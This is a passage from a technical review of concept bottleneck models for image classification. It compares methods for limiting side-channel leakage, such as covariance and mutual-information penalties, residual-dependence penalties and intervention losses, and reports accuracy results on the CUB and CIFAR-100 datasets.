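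Three methods reduce the dependence between the concept scores and the residual. The first penalises the squared covariances between concept scores and residual units. The second, whitening, transforms the scores and residual units together so that they are approximately uncorrelated. Both act only on linear relationships. The third penalises an estimate of the mutual information between the scores and the residual. Mutual information is zero only if the two are independent. A helper network learns to predict the residual from the concept scores, and the penalty measures how much better it predicts the residual of the same image than that of a different one.

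Zabounidis and colleagues trained the label predictor in all their models on true concept labels, and they let the gradient from the label loss pass only through the residual. They then measured label accuracy in four conditions: with the model's own concept scores, with true concepts, with another image's concept scores, and with a random residual. Besides CUB, they used CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes. Its concepts were 20 broader categories of five classes each, so perfect concepts alone allow 20% accuracy.

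| Dataset | Side channel | Accuracy (%) | With true concepts (%) | With another image's concepts (%) | With a random residual (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUB, class-level labels | None | 75 | 99 | 2 | – |
| CUB, class-level labels | No penalty | 79 | 93 | 75 | 4 |
| CUB, class-level labels | Covariance penalty | 79 | 94 | 61 | 16 |
| CUB, class-level labels | Mutual-information penalty | 76 | 96 | 19 | 44 |
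| CUB, instance-level labels | None | 47 | 37 | 2 | – |
| CUB, instance-level labels | No penalty | 76 | 77 | 74 | 2 |
| CUB, instance-level labels | Covariance penalty | 76 | 77 | 72 | 2 |
| CUB, instance-level labels | Mutual-information penalty | 73 | 75 | 54 | 5 |
| CIFAR-100 | None | 11 | 20 | 1 | – |
| CIFAR-100 | No penalty | 60 | 72 | 59 | 2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Covariance penalty | 60 | 73 | 59 | 2 |
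| CIFAR-100 | Mutual-information penalty | 60 | 83 | 8 | 11 |

Without a penalty, the model hardly depends on its concept scores. On CUB with class-level labels, the concepts are enough to identify every species, yet replacing the model's scores with another bird's lowers accuracy by only four points. Giving the same model the true concepts raises accuracy by 14 points. Improvement after corrections is therefore weak evidence that a model depends on its concepts, and Zabounidis and colleagues recommend also testing with wrong concepts.

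The mutual-information penalty works much better than the covariance penalty but lowers accuracy by up to three points. On CUB with class-level labels, whitening gave 60% accuracy with another image's concepts, about the same as the covariance penalty.

Instance-level labels favour grounded scores, but they contain less information about the species, so the label predictor relies almost entirely on the side channel. Even with the mutual-information penalty, it is still 54% accurate when given the wrong concepts.

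None of the penalties depends on which part of the image a concept score is computed from, so a "black tail" score computed from the head can be just as independent of the residual as one computed from the tail.

### Limiting how much the label depends on the residual

Debot and Marra directly measure how much a model depends on its side channel. They replace the image's residual with one that doesn't depend on the image, such as an average over the training set, and count how often the predicted label stays the same. They also penalize the difference between the two predictions, with a weight that sets how much accuracy the designer will give up for independence from the side channel.

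The tests covered photographs of faces and pairs of handwritten digits labelled with their sum. Models trained only for accuracy depended heavily on their side channels, even in the digit task, where the concepts determine the sum. With the penalty, models whose label predictor was a neural network solved the digit task almost without the side channel. A linear model that predicted whether a face looks young reached 84.75% accuracy with the penalty and 84.94% without it. With the penalty, its largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair".

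Linear label predictors couldn't do this on the digits. Debot and Marra explain why with a label that is 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present. No weighted sum of the two concepts predicts this label correctly, but a side channel can supply "the first without the second" and "the second without the first". Here the side channel makes up for a weak label predictor rather than for missing concepts.

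*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) combines an optional side channel with a designer-chosen graph of which concepts may affect which classes. It limits the side channel by dropping it at random during training. Debot and Marra found that this kind of dropout reduced dependence on the side channel less than their own penalty did.

Limiting the side channel could make the concept scores worse in joint training. If there are too few concepts and the model can't use the side channel, the label loss again rewards encoding label information in the scores. Debot and Marra's main formula avoids this by using true concepts in the label loss, but they also suggest adding the penalty to joint training.

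### Extra information inside the concept vectors

A concept embedding model (CEM) has a side channel within each concept. For concept j, the network computes two vectors from the image, vⱼ⁺ for when the concept is present and vⱼ⁻ for when it is absent, and mixes them according to the concept score:

vⱼ = ĉⱼ vⱼ⁺ + (1 − ĉⱼ) vⱼ⁻

The label predictor receives the mixed vectors. If a person sets "black tail" to 1, the model uses vⱼ⁺, which is still computed from the image, so it can differ between a crow and a grackle even when both score exactly 1.

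Saralajew and colleagues measured how much species information the concept scores leave out. They compared each model's species accuracy with that of a linear classifier trained on its frozen concept scores. For the CEM, they also compared it with that of a linear classifier trained on the model's vectors.

| Model | Concept labels | Model's own accuracy (%) | From scores (%) | From vectors (%) | Gap between own accuracy and scores |
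|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CEM | Class-level | 76.9 | 69.7 | 75.0 | 7.2 |
| Ordinary CBM | Class-level | 72.6 | 69.0 | – | 3.6 |
| CEM | Instance-level | 67.5 | 52.2 | 68.6 | 15.3 |
| Ordinary CBM | Instance-level | 58.2 | 57.2 | – | 1.0 |

An ordinary CBM predicts labels only from its concept scores, so its gap presumably comes from differences in how the two label predictors were fitted. Some of the CEM's gap may have the same cause. Comparing the two linear classifiers avoids most of this problem, and the CEM's vectors still beat its scores by 5.3 points with class-level labels and 16.3 with instance-level labels.

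These figures also allow a rough check of the gradient argument. With class-level labels, the CEM's scores predict the species as well as the ordinary CBM's, so the extra path hasn't reduced the species information in them. That makes sense if most of this information comes from the concept loss. With instance-level labels, the CEM's scores contain less species information than the ordinary CBM's. This is consistent with the idea that a side channel reduces the need for the scores to encode species, although the two models also differ in other ways.

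However, a concept score can contain less species information and still not be grounded in the relevant body part. In the blurring test, hiding that part lowered the concept score of the CEM trained with class-level labels by only 0.034.

In *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* (2025), setting all concepts to incorrect values also reduced a CEM's accuracy less than that of the paper's own model. This would be expected if the CEM's vectors let label information bypass the concept scores.

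### Is leakage harmful when concepts are missing?

Havasi and colleagues argue that leakage makes a CBM's explanations misleading, because a person would need to know the concept predictor in detail to understand why a small change in one score alters the label. Leakage can also make corrections harmful, as in the example of the crow and the grackle.

Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a model without leakage can't be accurate when the concepts are incomplete, and that its explanations are then partial too. On this view, leakage is benign if it is in the right place. Let C be the true concepts, X the image, Y the label and R the residual. The defence sets two conditions:

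- **Sufficiency**, I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C). The residual contains all the information about the label that is in the image but not in the concepts.
- **Localisation**, I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ). The component C̄ᵢ, which a correction changes, contributes as much to predicting the label as the true concept would. Rᵢ is the residual attached to concept i, and the subscript −i means all the other concepts.

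Localisation here refers to units in the network. It has nothing to do with locality, which is about regions of the image.

Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss, L_int, to encourage both conditions. L_int is the label loss computed with all the concept scores replaced by their true values. The label predictor then has to learn how correct concept values relate to the label, and the residual has to supply the information the concepts lack.

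The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts. A CBM with 500 unnamed units and a strong weight on L_int identified 73.3% of the birds, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM without a side channel. Their concept scores were about equally good, with AUCs of 93.7% and 93.9%. Of the five largest weights for each species, the two models shared 4.3 on average, nearly as many as two independent CBMs trained from different random starts (4.5). Without L_int, the model with unnamed units shared only 2.0 with the independent CBM.

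This is strong evidence that a large side channel need not ruin the label predictor's use of the concepts. It provides little evidence about how the concept predictor uses the image, because both conditions depend only on the values of the scores. A predictor that scores "black tail" from the tail and one that gives identical scores from the head meet the conditions equally well.

In another of Espinosa Zarlenga's experiments, a network trained with L_int but no concept loss still developed units that predicted their assigned concepts with an average AUC of 80.8%. The training never referred to body parts, and with class-level labels, recognising the species would be enough to predict the concepts.

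Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), including Espinosa Zarlenga, challenge the defence in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*. They prove that correcting a concept can increase the expected error by any amount, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds almost exactly. Espinosa Zarlenga had already noted that the defence's two conditions can't guarantee useful corrections, because a correction's usefulness also depends on the label predictor.

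The harm arises because a correction changes the concept score but not the residual. Suppose the model always misses the black tails of juveniles of one species, and a residual unit is 1 only for those juveniles. The label predictor learns to predict that species when the concept score indicates "no black tail" and this unit is 1. When a person corrects the tail score, the label predictor receives a combination that was absent from its training data, and its prediction could be anything.

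L_int covers only the case in which someone corrects every concept, which rarely happens in practice. Verghese and colleagues therefore trained models on 80 different sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. With L_int, 91.2% of the orders at some point raised the average label loss above its level before any correction. Adding a loss that penalises any single correction that makes the prediction worse reduced this share to 51.4%. The researchers block this loss's gradient at the concept scores, so it can't act on them directly.

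The harm was widespread but small. With L_int alone, the largest increase in the average label loss was 0.0054, and the added loss term reduced it to 0.0004. Correcting all 50 concepts in the models trained with L_int alone also lowered the label loss by only 0.0019. These models seem to depend mostly on their side channels, much like Zabounidis and colleagues' models with instance-level labels.

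A different solution is to update the residual whenever someone corrects a concept. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, model the concepts and the residual as one multivariate Gaussian distribution. For variables with means μ and covariances Σ, learning the true value of c changes the expected residual to

μ_z + Σ_zc Σ_cc⁻¹ (c − μ_c)

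They report that their model is more accurate than competing models on incomplete sets of concepts, and that corrections still work. The update works only if the residual is correlated with the concepts, and Zabounidis and colleagues designed their penalties to remove that correlation.

Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be benign, but argue that judging whether it is benign requires knowing where the extra information comes from and whether the concept scores stay grounded. Tests that only correct concepts and check the predicted label can't show whether the scores stay grounded.

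### Grounding with and without a side channel

None of these studies trains the same CBM with and without a side channel and then tests which part of the image its concept scores depend on. Comparisons between CEMs and ordinary CBMs come closest, but their results conflict. In the masking test by Raman and colleagues, hiding the relevant part changed neither model's scores on CUB much more than hiding another part did. On Bader and colleagues' pictures of birds with one altered attribute, the CEM did much better than the ordinary CBMs. A CEM also differs from an ordinary CBM in how it represents concepts and in its training, which includes random corrections, so neither result isolates the effect of the side channel.

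A controlled experiment would train a joint CBM with and without a residual, using the same network and λ, and hide either the relevant part or an unrelated one. It would repeat this with class-level and instance-level concept labels. If the gradient argument is right, the residual should make little difference with class-level labels, because the concept loss already rewards recognising the species. Any improvement should be larger with instance-level labels and a small λ, when the label loss has the most influence on the scores.
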